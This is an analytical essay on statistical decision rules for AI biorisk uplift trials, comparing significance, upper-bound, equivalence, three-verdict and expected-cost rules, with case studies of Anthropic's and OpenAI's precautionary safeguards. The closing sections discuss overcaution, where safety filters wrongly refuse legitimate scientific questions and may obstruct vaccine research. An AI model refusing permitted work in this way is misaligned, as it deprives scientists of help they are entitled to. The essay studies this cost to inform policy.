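With precise data, the traditional test fails a discharger for a difference that the EPA considers tolerable, and the reversed test passes the discharger because the data show that the difference is tolerable. With noisy data, neither test rejects its starting hypothesis, so the traditional test passes the discharger and the reversed test fails it. The EPA argues that the reversed test gives dischargers a reason to improve their laboratories or test more organisms, because a discharger with clean water can then "prove a negative". It also notes that dischargers have to decide on the extra testing before the test begins.

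Researchers had proposed the reversed test in 1995, but regulators could not readily use it. According to the California Water Boards, the original paper did not settle how large an effect was unacceptable, and without that figure there was no hypothesis to test. AI developers who describe their thresholds only in words have the same problem.

Moore and Moore (2013) object that the EPA's test starts from the assumption that every sample is toxic and increases the risk of false failures, particularly when the organisms vary a lot. They are right about the risk, and it would be larger in uplift trials, since novices differ in skill and persistence at least as much as water fleas differ in fertility. More participants would reduce the risk, but human participants are much harder to obtain than test organisms.

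California's water regulator adopted the test in 2020, and dischargers challenged it in court. In August 2025, the California Court of Appeal held in *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025) that the state could not use the test for federal wastewater permits, but it upheld the rest of the policy. The California Supreme Court (2025) agreed to review the case and listed it as pending in December. It will consider only whether the test violates federal regulations and how far courts should defer to the agencies' interpretations, so its decision is unlikely to settle whether the statistics are sound.

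The EPA allowed miss rates of between 5% and 25% at the unacceptable level, depending on the species and type of test. For each combination, it chose the lowest miss rate at which a routine laboratory would wrongly fail water with a true effect of 10% no more than 5% of the time. The agency had therefore fixed two effect sizes, one at which a discharge should usually fail and a smaller one at which it should usually pass.

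An AI developer could choose, besides its threshold, a lower level of uplift at which a model should normally be cleared. If the threshold were 2.8×, the lower level 1.5× and the unaided success rate 25%, a trial using a one-sided 95% bound would need about 75 people per group to have an 80% chance of clearing a model with 1.5× uplift. With only 35 per group, the chance would be about even. Knowing this before the trial, the developer could recruit more participants, openly accept a higher risk of failing to clear such a model, or apply the safeguards without running the trial.

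## Equivalence tests, three verdicts and undecided trials

Under the upper-bound rule, a developer declares a crossing if a trial shows that uplift is above the threshold, but also if the trial was too small to show much. Anyone who hears only the verdict cannot tell a dangerous model from a poorly tested one. Statisticians who work on drugs and crops have faced a similar problem, and a developer could follow their methods by adding a third verdict, "undecided".

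### Testing for equivalence

A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. Too little might not work and too much might be harmful, so the difference has to be small in both directions. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes a test for this. The company sets a lower and an upper limit on the difference and runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at or below the lower limit, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper limit. The company concludes that the drugs are equivalent only if it can reject both hypotheses, usually at the 5% level. At that level, the procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

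A company that cannot reject one or both of the hypotheses has not shown that the drugs differ. Schuirmann notes that a further study of the same drugs could still show that they are equivalent.

Schuirmann, who worked at the FDA, compared his procedure with an older method that resembles the significance rule with a power requirement. Under the older method, companies concluded that two drugs were equivalent if a test found no significant difference between them and its estimated power was at least 80%. In his example, the equivalence limits are 20 units either way and the study has about a dozen participants. If the measured difference is 10 units with a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the old method finds the drugs equivalent. If the standard error is only 2, the same difference is significant and the old method does not find them equivalent.

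The two one-sided tests reverse both verdicts. The precise study shows that the difference is well within 20 units, but the imprecise study is too noisy to show this. With a standard error above about 11, a company could not conclude equivalence even if it measured no difference.

An equivalence test for uplift could use limits of 2.8× and its reciprocal, about 0.36×. The Active Site trial would fail this test because the 90% interval for its main outcome, by the log formula, runs from about 0.27× to 2.3×. That rules out an uplift of 2.8× but leaves open the possibility that the model cuts novices' success by almost three-quarters. A model that bad would need no safeguards against helping novices, so a developer can drop the lower test and keep only the upper one, which is the upper-bound rule. Very poor results with a model might mean that participants never learned to use it, which would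 be a reason to improve the trial but not to declare a crossing.

### Three verdicts from one interval

The lower end of the interval becomes useful if the developer compares it with the threshold too. Under the three-verdict scheme, uplift is:

- **ruled out** if the whole confidence interval is below the minimum effect of concern;
- **ruled in** if the whole interval is above it;
- **undecided** if the interval contains it.

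If the minimum uplift is 3×, the invented trial with ten people per group is undecided, because its interval runs from 0.5× to 8.6×. A trial with the same success rates but a thousand people per group would rule out an uplift of 3× or more.

The table shows how often a trial with 100 people per group would reach each verdict with a 95% interval and a minimum of 3×, assuming that 20% of novices succeed unaided. The figures are based on the normal approximation.

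| True uplift | Ruled out | Undecided | Ruled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no effect) | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 2× | 41% | 59% | under 0.1% |
| 3× | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 4× | under 0.1% | 71% | 29% |

Wrong verdicts are rare only because the developer so often reaches no verdict. Even this fairly large trial would usually fail to show that a model that quadruples novices' success exceeds the 2.8× threshold, because the measured uplift has to be far above the threshold. If 10 out of 100 people succeeded in the control group, 52 out of 100 would have to succeed with the model, an uplift of 5.2×, before the lower end of the interval rose above 2.8×.

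### A middle range of effects is not the same as uncertainty

Anthropic's two multiples from 2025, 2.8× and 5×, also divide results into three ranges. Unlike the middle verdict in the three-verdict scheme, the middle range is a range of true effects.

Suppose a developer tested thousands of people and found an uplift of 3.5×, with an interval from 3.3× to 3.7×. The estimate would be precise, but the developer still wouldn't know what to do because it has no policy for models in that range. Testing more people would not help. A small trial might also measure 3.5×, but with an interval from 1.5× to 8×. A developer with that result would need more data, because the model could be acceptable, dangerous or in between.

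A developer that wants two thresholds should therefore choose an action for the range between them, such as monitoring suspicious conversations without blocking them. The FDA did this with its two limits for diabetes drugs, where the action was a further trial after approval. The developer would still need a separate rule for intervals that contain one or both thresholds.

### A highly significant result that remains undecided

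*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a trial by the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and academic colleagues. It involved 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. Ten participants, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long task each, either with or without the models.

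People in the AI condition could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

The headline figure of 4.16× has a 95% odds-ratio interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If *p* is the control group's accuracy, an odds ratio converts to an uplift ratio as follows:

uplift ratio = odds ratio / (1 − *p* + *p* × odds ratio).

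If *p* is 5%, the uplift ratio is about 3.6×, with an interval from about 2.4× to 5.3×. (Dividing the rounded accuracies gives 3.4×.) The conversion is rough because it treats the 5% as exact.

A developer using any of the earlier rules would declare that the model had crossed a 2.8× threshold, because the p-value is far below one in a million and both the measured uplift and its upper bound are above 2.8×. But the three-verdict scheme leaves the result undecided, because the lower end of the interval is below 2.8×. Treating the odds ratio as the uplift ratio would not change this, since the lower end of its interval, 2.63, is also below 2.8.

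On the logarithmic scale, the measured uplift is about six standard errors above 1× but only 1.2 above 2.8×. The trial is overwhelming evidence that the models helped, good evidence that they more than doubled accuracy, and only weak evidence that uplift exceeded 2.8×. If the true uplift is 3.6×, the researchers would need about five times as much data for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 2.8×.

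The average also hides large differences between tasks. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, participants scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without, a ratio of 5.4×. On a long virology design task, they scored 53.4% with the models and 58.2% without. The researchers think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper for that task. With a control score of 58.2%, even perfect answers would have meant an uplift of only 1.7×, so a developer who had chosen this task as the main outcome could not have reached 2.8×.

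The interval depends on how well the analysis accounts for differences between participants. The ten non-technical participants would have written all of the roughly 390 answers, based on the number of questions and the planned number of answers to each. Treating these answers as independent would make the interval too narrow, and a wider interval would make the verdict even less certain.

Other findings suggest that a skilled user could get more out of the models than the trial showed. The best model alone outscored novices with AI on most of the benchmarks that allowed the comparison. On molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes.

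None of this shows that the models crossed Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic derived the 2.8× figure for a real-world trial. But a developer who reported only "undecided" would omit a great deal of information.

### How European regulators grade modified crops

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has used a finer scale. Companies that want to sell a genetically modified crop in the EU compare it with a conventional counterpart, for example on nutrient content. Some companies tested only for statistically significant differences, an approach with the same weaknesses as the significance rule for uplift.

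EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010) proposed two tests for each characteristic of a modified crop. A difference test shows whether the crop differs from its counterpart, which could indicate a hazard. An equivalence test shows whether the crop falls within the normal range of commercial varieties. Van Der Voet and Paoletti write in *Equivalence Testing Approaches in Genetically Modified Organism Risk Assessment* that EFSA has used both tests together since 2011.

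van der Voet, Perry and colleagues (2011), in *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, sort the results into four classes. If the whole interval is inside the equivalence limits, the crop is equivalent, and if the whole interval is outside them, it is non-equivalent. When the interval crosses a limit, the class depends on the measured value. If this is inside the limits, equivalence is "more likely than not", and if it is outside, non-equivalence is.

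These classes combine three tests that correspond to rules for uplift. The equivalence test limits the "consumer's risk" of accepting an unacceptable crop, much as the upper-bound rule limits misses. The non-equivalence test limits the "producer's risk" of rejecting an acceptable one, like a requirement to rule uplift in. The third test compares only the measured value with the limit, which splits the risk between consumer and producer because a borderline crop has an even chance of passing. van der Voet and colleagues use all three because field data vary so much that acceptable crops would often fail the equivalence test.

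The next table applies both schemes to published uplift trials, using a threshold of 2.8×. The rows for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 assume that Anthropic's ± figures are standard deviations.

| Trial | Measured uplift | 95% interval | Three-verdict scheme | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, core laboratory tasks | 0.79× | 0.24–2.62× | Ruled out | Below |
| Claude Sonnet 4, written plans | 1.70× | 1.2–2.5× | Ruled out | Below |
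| Claude Opus 4, written plans | 2.53× | 1.8–3.6× | Undecided | More likely below |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, computer tasks | about 3.6× | 2.4–5.3× | Undecided | More likely above |
| Los Alamos, first attempts | 3× | 0.45–20× | Undecided | More likely above |

The four classes separate Opus 4 from the computer-based trial, which seems right, but they group that trial with the Los Alamos pilot, where the result depended on two extra successes among ten people. "More likely than not" is also a generous description of the pilot, because it would be accurate only if an uplift above 2.8× had been about as plausible as a lower one before anyone saw the data. A developer should therefore publish the interval whichever labels it uses.

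EFSA also had trouble setting limits, because hardly anyone had agreed on them beforehand. It had companies grow commercial varieties in the same trial and based the limits on how much those varieties differed. An AI developer could measure the uplift from help that society already accepts, such as textbooks or a human tutor. However, van der Voet and colleagues caution that their limits describe natural variation and are not true safety limits. Crops at least have a long history of safe use, which a previous AI model used as a baseline would lack.

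They suggest that a crop with results in either of the two middle classes may need further safety evaluation. A developer whose uplift trial ends this way also needs more evidence, but has to decide what safeguards to apply in the meantime.

### What two companies did while undecided

If an "undecided" verdict requires no extra safeguards, a developer can avoid them by running a small trial, as it could under the significance rule. If the verdict does require them, the developer is following the upper-bound rule but being more open about its reasons. The developer could also delay release until a larger trial settles the matter, which could take months.

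In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, as its policy required for any model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The Opus 4 trial was only one reason for the decision. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not determined that the model needed them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary and to start finding their faults. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 at release and said it might return the model to the lower standard, but it did not set a date for a decision in its announcement.

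OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the launch as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had done so. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures.

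Neither company later resolved the question it had left open. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it renewed the classification in almost identical wording, again saying that it lacked definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach.

In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic (2026) described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It had supported the Active Site trial to learn more and found its results ambiguous too. Anthropic kept the safeguards in place and now applies them to its most capable models by default. The provisional measure has in effect become permanent, though the company never showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

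### The information in a precautionary verdict

The case for applying safeguards by default is that a company can switch off an unnecessary filter, but it cannot take back help it has already given to an attacker or recover stolen model weights. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, cited OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent as a best practice for other developers.

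The objection is that a verdict reached this way carries almost no information about the model. Under the upper-bound rule with a threshold of 3× and ten people per group, a developer will declare a crossing for about 71% of models that have no effect and 93% of those with an uplift of 3×. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a model is equally likely to have no effect or a 3× uplift. A declared crossing should raise their probability that it has a 3× uplift only from 50% to about 57%. With a hundred people per group, a declared crossing should raise that probability to about 99%.

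This matters because companies also use thresholds to warn other people. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But it concluded that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. If a company describes every capable model as possibly dangerous, governments will find it hard to tell when the evidence has changed.

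Anthropic said that it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that this might not be true of higher levels, some of which might be impossible without collective action. After an undecided trial, a company may accept a filter it does not need, but it is much less likely to accept an indefinite delay.

The best reply is to report the verdict separately from the safeguards. A developer could announce that uplift is undecided, that the safeguards apply provisionally, and that it will publish the results of a larger trial by a given date. Outsiders could then distinguish this model from one that the developer had found to provide uplift. They could also use the date to check whether the developer was trying to settle the question.

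Setting a date for a retest provides the missing information only if the retest is large enough to reach a verdict, which may be unaffordable for a model close to the threshold. New models also appear faster than trials finish. Anthropic noted that more powerful models were available by the time its wet-lab studies ended. A late result can still be useful, mostly when it rules in dangerous uplift for the older model, because a more capable successor almost certainly needs safeguards too. If the trial rules uplift out, the developer can relax the safeguards on the older model but learns little about the new one.

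The developer must also decide in advance what happens if the retest date passes without a result. If the safeguards lapsed automatically, a developer could remove them by doing nothing. It would be safer to keep them in place and require the developer to announce that the retest is overdue, along with the confidence interval from the last trial and the number of participants needed to settle the question.

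## How often each rule errs and what the errors cost

After an inconclusive trial, a developer still has to choose between ordinary and stronger safeguards, and either choice may be wrong. How often the choice is wrong depends on the decision rule, the precision of the trial and how much the model really helps novices.

### Four rules on a weak and a precise trial

The comparison below assumes that the logarithm of the measured uplift ratio is normally distributed around the logarithm of the true ratio. The threshold is 2.8×, and every test is one-sided at the 5% level. On the log scale, the weak trial has a standard error of 0.65, about the same as for Active Site's main outcome, and the precise trial has a standard error of 0.2. A laboratory trial in which 6.6% of each group succeeded would need about 700 people per group to be that precise.

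The fourth rule, proven exceedance, is the strictest. The developer declares a crossing only if the lower confidence bound is above 2.8×, so the trial has to show dangerous uplift.

| Trial | Rule | Measured uplift needed to declare | Chance of declaring at true uplift of 1× | At 2× | At 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Significance test | 2.9× | 5% | 28% | 69% |
| Weak | Point estimate | 2.8× | 6% | 30% | 71% |
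| Weak | Upper bound | 0.96× | 52% | 87% | 99% |
| Weak | Proven exceedance | 8.2× | under 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Precise | Significance test | 1.4× | 5% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Precise | Point estimate | 2.8× | under 0.1% | 5% | 96% |
| Precise | Upper bound | 2.0× | under 0.1% | 49% | over 99.9% |
| Precise | Proven exceedance | 3.9× | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 56% |

Declaring a crossing at a true uplift of 1× or 2× is a false alarm, and failing to declare one at 4× is a miss.

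In the weak trial, the significance test and the point estimate give almost the same results because, at this standard error, a measured uplift has to reach 2.9× to be significant, which happens to be close to the threshold. In the precise trial, a measured uplift of 1.4× is enough to be significant, so the test catches every model with a true uplift of 4× but also raises a false alarm for almost every model with a true uplift of 2×.

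The point-estimate rule keeps the cutoff at 2.8×, so better data reduce both kinds of error. It misses 29% of models with an uplift of 4× in the weak trial and 4% in the precise one.

In the weak trial, the upper-bound rule's cutoff is so low that a developer can clear a model only if the people who used it did slightly worse than the control group. When the model has no effect, that happens roughly half the time. In the precise trial, the cutoff rises to 2.0×. A model that doubles novices' success is almost exactly at that cutoff, so the developer declares a crossing about half the time.

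Proven exceedance produces almost no false alarms, but the developer misses 86% of models with 4× uplift when using the weak trial and 44% when using the precise one.

As trials become more precise, the cutoffs for the last three rules all approach 2.8×. These rules would nearly always agree in a large enough trial, and the choice between them matters because real trials are small. The significance test's cutoff approaches 1× instead, so it disagrees more with the other rules as trials get larger.

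### Choosing by expected cost

No rule in the table has the fewest errors at every level of uplift, so a developer has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. The expected-cost rule uses that decision directly. Let *q* be the probability, given the data, that true uplift is at or above the threshold.

1. If the developer declares a crossing, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, and the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C(false alarm).
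2. If it does not, it is wrong with probability *q*, and the expected cost is *q* × C(miss).
3. Declaring is cheaper when *q* × C(miss) is greater than (1 − *q*) × C(false alarm).
4. Rearranging gives the rule: declare a crossing when *q* is greater than C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

The cutoff for *q* depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the developer should declare a crossing whenever *q* is above 10%.

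Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to monitor a patient or treat aggressively. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Charles Manski (2026) derives a threshold of the same form. It equals the loss from treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from only monitoring a sick one. The doctor should treat aggressively if the probability of illness is above this threshold, and Manski points out that the doctor can know this without knowing the exact probability.

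A developer can declare a crossing when *q* is only 10%, just as a doctor can treat a patient without believing the patient is probably ill. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues more generally that when the evidence fits several hypotheses, a decision maker need not accept one and reject the others.

The expected-cost rule can also handle more than two actions. Suppose a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, and the developer could monitor conversations without blocking them. Monitoring costs a fifth as much as unnecessary full safeguards and halves the harm from a miss. The developer should then do nothing extra if *q* is below about 2%, monitor if it is between 2% and 8%, and apply full safeguards above that. (The costs are invented.)

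### The cost ratio that each rule implies

To calculate *q*, the developer needs both the trial result and a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each possible level of uplift before seeing the data. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats all values of the log ratio as equally plausible. With it, the probabilities after the trial follow a normal curve centred on the measured value, with a standard deviation equal to the trial's standard error.

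If the one-sided upper bound is exactly 2.8×, 5% of that curve lies above the threshold. A developer using the upper-bound rule therefore declares a crossing whenever *q* is above 5%. That is the best choice if C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)) is 0.05, which means a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With a two-sided 95% interval, the developer declares a crossing whenever *q* is above 2.5%, which is the best choice if a miss is 39 times as bad.

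Under the point-estimate rule, the developer declares the threshold crossed when *q* is above 50%, which gives a false alarm and a miss equal weight. Proven exceedance requires *q* to be above 95%, which gives a false alarm 19 times the weight of a miss. That weighting is hard to justify when a miss could contribute to an epidemic.

The significance test does not weigh misses against false alarms in a fixed ratio. In the weak trial, a barely significant result corresponds to a *q* of about 52%, so the two errors count about equally. In the precise trial, the same p-value corresponds to a *q* of about 0.02%, so a miss counts as more than 4,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In a trial as small as the Los Alamos pilot, *q* would have to reach about 72%, so a false alarm would count as about 2.6 times as bad as a miss. A developer using this rule therefore changes the relative weight of the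 two errors whenever it changes the number of participants, even though the danger is the same.

The next table gives each rule's average cost to a developer who thinks true uplifts of 1×, 2× and 4× are equally likely. A false alarm has a cost of 1.

| Rule | Weak trial, equal costs | Weak trial, miss costs 19 | Precise trial, equal costs | Precise trial, miss costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test | 0.21 | 2.09 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
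| Point estimate | 0.22 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Upper bound | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Proven exceedance | 0.29 | 5.47 | 0.15 | 2.82 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the point estimate is the best rule in the precise trial and practically tied for best in the weak one. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the upper bound is best in both trials.

The weak trial is hardly worth running in the second case. A developer who applied the safeguards without any trial would do so unnecessarily two-thirds of the time but never miss a model that had crossed the threshold, for an average loss of 0.67. The weak trial lowers that only to 0.55, while the precise trial lowers it to 0.16.

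The expected-cost rule requires an estimate of what a miss would cost, which nobody knows. But a developer who uses any of the other rules also acts as if it had a cost ratio, even if it has never thought about one. A company that chooses 5% because it is conventional makes the same decisions as one that chooses 5% because it endorses a ratio of 19.

A better version of the objection is that the developer should not choose the ratio. Most false alarms hurt the developer, through lost business and annoyed customers, while other people bear almost all the harm from a miss. A developer that estimated the harms honestly but counted only its own would choose a ratio that was far too low. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the ratio, or at least for developers to publish theirs.

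### Losses that grow with the size of the error

The analysis so far has treated every miss as equally bad, but missing a 10× uplift is presumably worse than missing a 3× uplift. Statisticians account for this by measuring regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision someone could have made knowing the truth.

Manski (2019) argues in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* that researchers should use statistical decision theory instead of hypothesis tests to choose between treatments. His 2026 paper repeats three criticisms he first made with the economist Aleksey Tetenov: hypothesis tests allow very different rates of false positives and false negatives without a reason, they ignore how much harm each error does, and the standard theory covers only choices between two options.

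*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) illustrates the second criticism. Patients live for one year on the existing treatment and would live for either four months or five years on a new one, but nobody knows which. A conventional test has a 5% chance of recommending the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better. Wrongly rejecting it deprives patients of four years of life, so the expected loss is 0.8 years. Swapping the two error rates would reduce that loss to 0.2 years. Wrongly recommending the new treatment shortens life by eight months, so the expected loss from that error would rise only to about 0.13 years. The largest expected loss would therefore fall by three quarters, with the same data.

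In *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, Manski and Tetenov (2015) accept that a Bayesian approach is compelling for someone with a credible prior, but note that statisticians have struggled to say where such a prior should come from. They prefer to use the largest expected regret across all the possibilities the decision maker takes seriously. They propose making a trial large enough to keep this maximum below a set amount, such as the smallest difference that matters to patients. A developer could choose the size of an uplift trial in the same way, without specifying the power of a test.

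If the two kinds of regret count equally, this approach usually favours the option that did better in the trial. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020) found that choosing the treatment with the better trial result worked much better than hypothesis testing. The point-estimate rule is the equivalent for uplift. But equal weights are easier to defend when comparing two drugs for the same patients than when one error inconveniences users with filters and the other could lead to an epidemic.

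Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, allows different weights for the regret from adopting an inferior treatment and the regret from rejecting a superior one. He also uses regret to judge conventional hypothesis tests. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature, gives the condition linking the weight to the cutoff when estimates are normally distributed. Solving this condition for a one-sided 5% test gives a weight of about 102, meaning a regulator would have to care that many times as much about the harm from bad new drugs as about the benefits lost by rejecting good ones. For a 1% test, the weight is about 970.

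The upper-bound rule reverses the starting hypothesis, so the weight of 102 applies to misses. This is much higher than 19 because regret is proportional to the log-scale distance between the true uplift and the threshold. When the upper bound is just above 2.8×, the true uplift is probably either far below the threshold or slightly above it. A false alarm would then be a large error and a miss a small one, so the developer must weight misses more heavily to justify declaring. With a flat prior and proportional losses, the weight is about 80, and using the worst case instead of the average raises it to 102.

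A developer who publishes a cost ratio should therefore also say whether it assumes that all misses are equally harmful. The point-estimate rule weights the two errors equally whether that is true or harm rises in proportion to log uplift. In the second case, though, the upper-bound rule is much more cautious than a reader would expect from its cost ratio of 19.

### Applying the expected-cost rule to Active Site

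The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues put the probability that uplift was above 2.62× at 2.5%, so the probability that it was above 2.8× is even lower. A developer should therefore declare a crossing only if a miss is at least 39 times as harmful as a false alarm.

If the pooled probabilities follow a bell curve on the log scale, the probability of an effect above 2.8× is about 1.5% to 2%, and the cost ratio would have to be around 60. As a check, the same curve gives an 85% chance that the models helped at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues reported. The table compares this analysis with two other ways of analysing the trial.

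| Analysis | Estimated uplift | Probability of 2.8× or more | Cost ratio at which to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, flat prior | 0.79× | 2.6% | about 38 |
| Pooled, a typical laboratory task | 1.42× | 1.5–2% | about 60 |
| Pooled, the three core tasks | 1.32× | 0.6% | about 170 |

The flat prior gives the highest probability of dangerous uplift even though it has the lowest estimate, because there were so few successes on the main outcome.

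A developer with a cost ratio of 19 would clear the models under all three analyses, and one with a ratio of 200 would declare a crossing under all three. Only developers with ratios in between have to choose among the analyses. A rough range for the ratio is therefore often enough, which partly answers the worry that the costs are unknown.

A developer with a threshold for real-world uplift would have to translate it into a laboratory equivalent before using these probabilities.

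### Expert forecasts as priors

Critics of Bayesian methods object that a developer could pick a prior to get the answer it wants. Forecasts collected for the Active Site trial show how serious this problem is and how to limit it.

Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) to predict the results before seeing them.

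The next table combines Active Site's main outcome with each of three priors, which come from three sets of respondents' median forecasts for the core tasks. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of the uplift respondents expected. The calculation also assumes that each prior is a bell curve on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts 95% of the probability between about 0.4 and 2.7 times the central value.

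| Source of the prior | Forecast success, internet and model groups | Uplift expected before the trial | Estimate after the trial | Probability of 2.8× or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% and 27% | 2.25× | 1.5× | 6.3% |
| Superforecasters | 8% and 16% | 2× | 1.4× | 4.3% |
| Virologists | 30% and 40% | 1.3× | 1.1× | 0.9% |

With a cost ratio of 19, a developer declares a crossing if *q* is above 5%. It would therefore declare one using the prior from all respondents, but not using the prior from superforecasters or virologists. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the three groups surveyed, although Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences noisy. A developer that wanted to clear its model could still choose the virologists' prior on the grounds that they know the most about laboratory work.

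A developer can remedy this by registering the prior before the trial, including who will make the forecasts, how the developer will combine them and how wide the resulting curve will be. The survey shows that this is practical. A developer could also register two priors, one weighted toward little uplift and the other toward a lot, and clear the model only if both give a *q* below the limit.

If a developer's prior is too narrow, even a large measured uplift will barely change its estimate. After learning the 2025 results, the median respondent predicted that 7% of a model group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range measures how much respondents disagreed with one another, and each of them may have been far less certain than it suggests. If a developer used that range as the width of its prior and assumed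 that 6.6% of the internet group would succeed again, a new trial that measured an uplift of 8×, with the same standard error as the old one, would raise the developer's estimate only to about 1.2×.

Forecasters can also err in the same direction. In 2025 most of them overestimated uplift, which would have made a developer more cautious. A later panel could underestimate it, and Parry and colleagues note that AI models' benchmark scores have improved faster than most forecasters expected.

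Using no prior amounts to assuming a flat one, which treats a huge uplift as just as plausible beforehand as a small one. The less data a trial produces, the closer *q* moves to 50%, regardless of what is already known about the model. This makes the upper-bound rule cautious after a weak trial. A developer might well want that caution, but it comes from the flat prior as well as from the data.

### What a miss might cost

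The same survey offers a rough way to estimate the harm from a miss. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the model group succeeded compared with 5% of the internet group. Respondents therefore associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with roughly twice the risk of an outbreak.

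Raising the annual probability of a $1 trillion loss by 0.4 percentage points adds $4 billion a year in expected losses. If a miss costs that much, a cost ratio of 19 misses to false alarms implies that a false alarm costs about $210 million a year. A company that uses the upper-bound rule could check whether unnecessary safeguards would cost it that much. If they would cost less, the rule is not cautious enough.

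The $4 billion figure could be too low because it counts only the minimum damage from a qualifying outbreak. It could also be too high because the forecasts were about the whole world, and one company's safeguards would prevent only part of the additional risk. In Righetti's scenario, with an uplift of 11× and several indirect effects, the cost was roughly $100 billion a year.

The respondents also disagreed widely about the initial risk. A quarter put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. If an uplift of 5× doubled each person's estimate, a miss would cost at most $50 million a year by the first group's estimates and at least $10 billion by the second's. With false alarms costing $210 million, the two groups could disagree about the safeguards even if they agreed about the trial, because the first would tolerate a fairly high probability of dangerous uplift before declaring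 and the second would declare at about 2%.

Learning the trial's results brought the estimates closer together. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The null result was no use under the significance rule, but it still helped people estimate the cost of an attack.

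### What false alarms cost

A false alarm leads a company to spend time building safeguards and computing power running them. Scientists also lose the answers that the filters wrongly block. Righetti, in an article for METR, describes false positives as models refusing to answer scientific questions and expects them to matter more as AI becomes more useful for science. The article does not give a rate, so it is evidence that this harm exists but not of how large it is.

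If each wrongly refused question wastes 15 minutes of a scientist's time, at $80 an hour, refusals alone would cost $210 million a year only if the filters refused more than 10 million legitimate questions a year, or about 29,000 a day. A small specialist model could not reach that number, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users conceivably could.

Fifteen minutes is too low an estimate of the harm from a false alarm if the scientist gives up. Someone working on a vaccine asks many of the same questions as someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, so the filters are most likely to obstruct research that protects people from epidemics. If a refusal delayed a vaccine, the false alarm would also lead to deaths, and the cost ratio could be much lower than if the refusal caused only inconvenience.

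Developers could measure much of this by having biologists review a random sample of blocked questions, counting how many were legitimate, and asking the users what they did next. Without such data, a company can only guess whether its safeguards are a minor or a serious burden on science.

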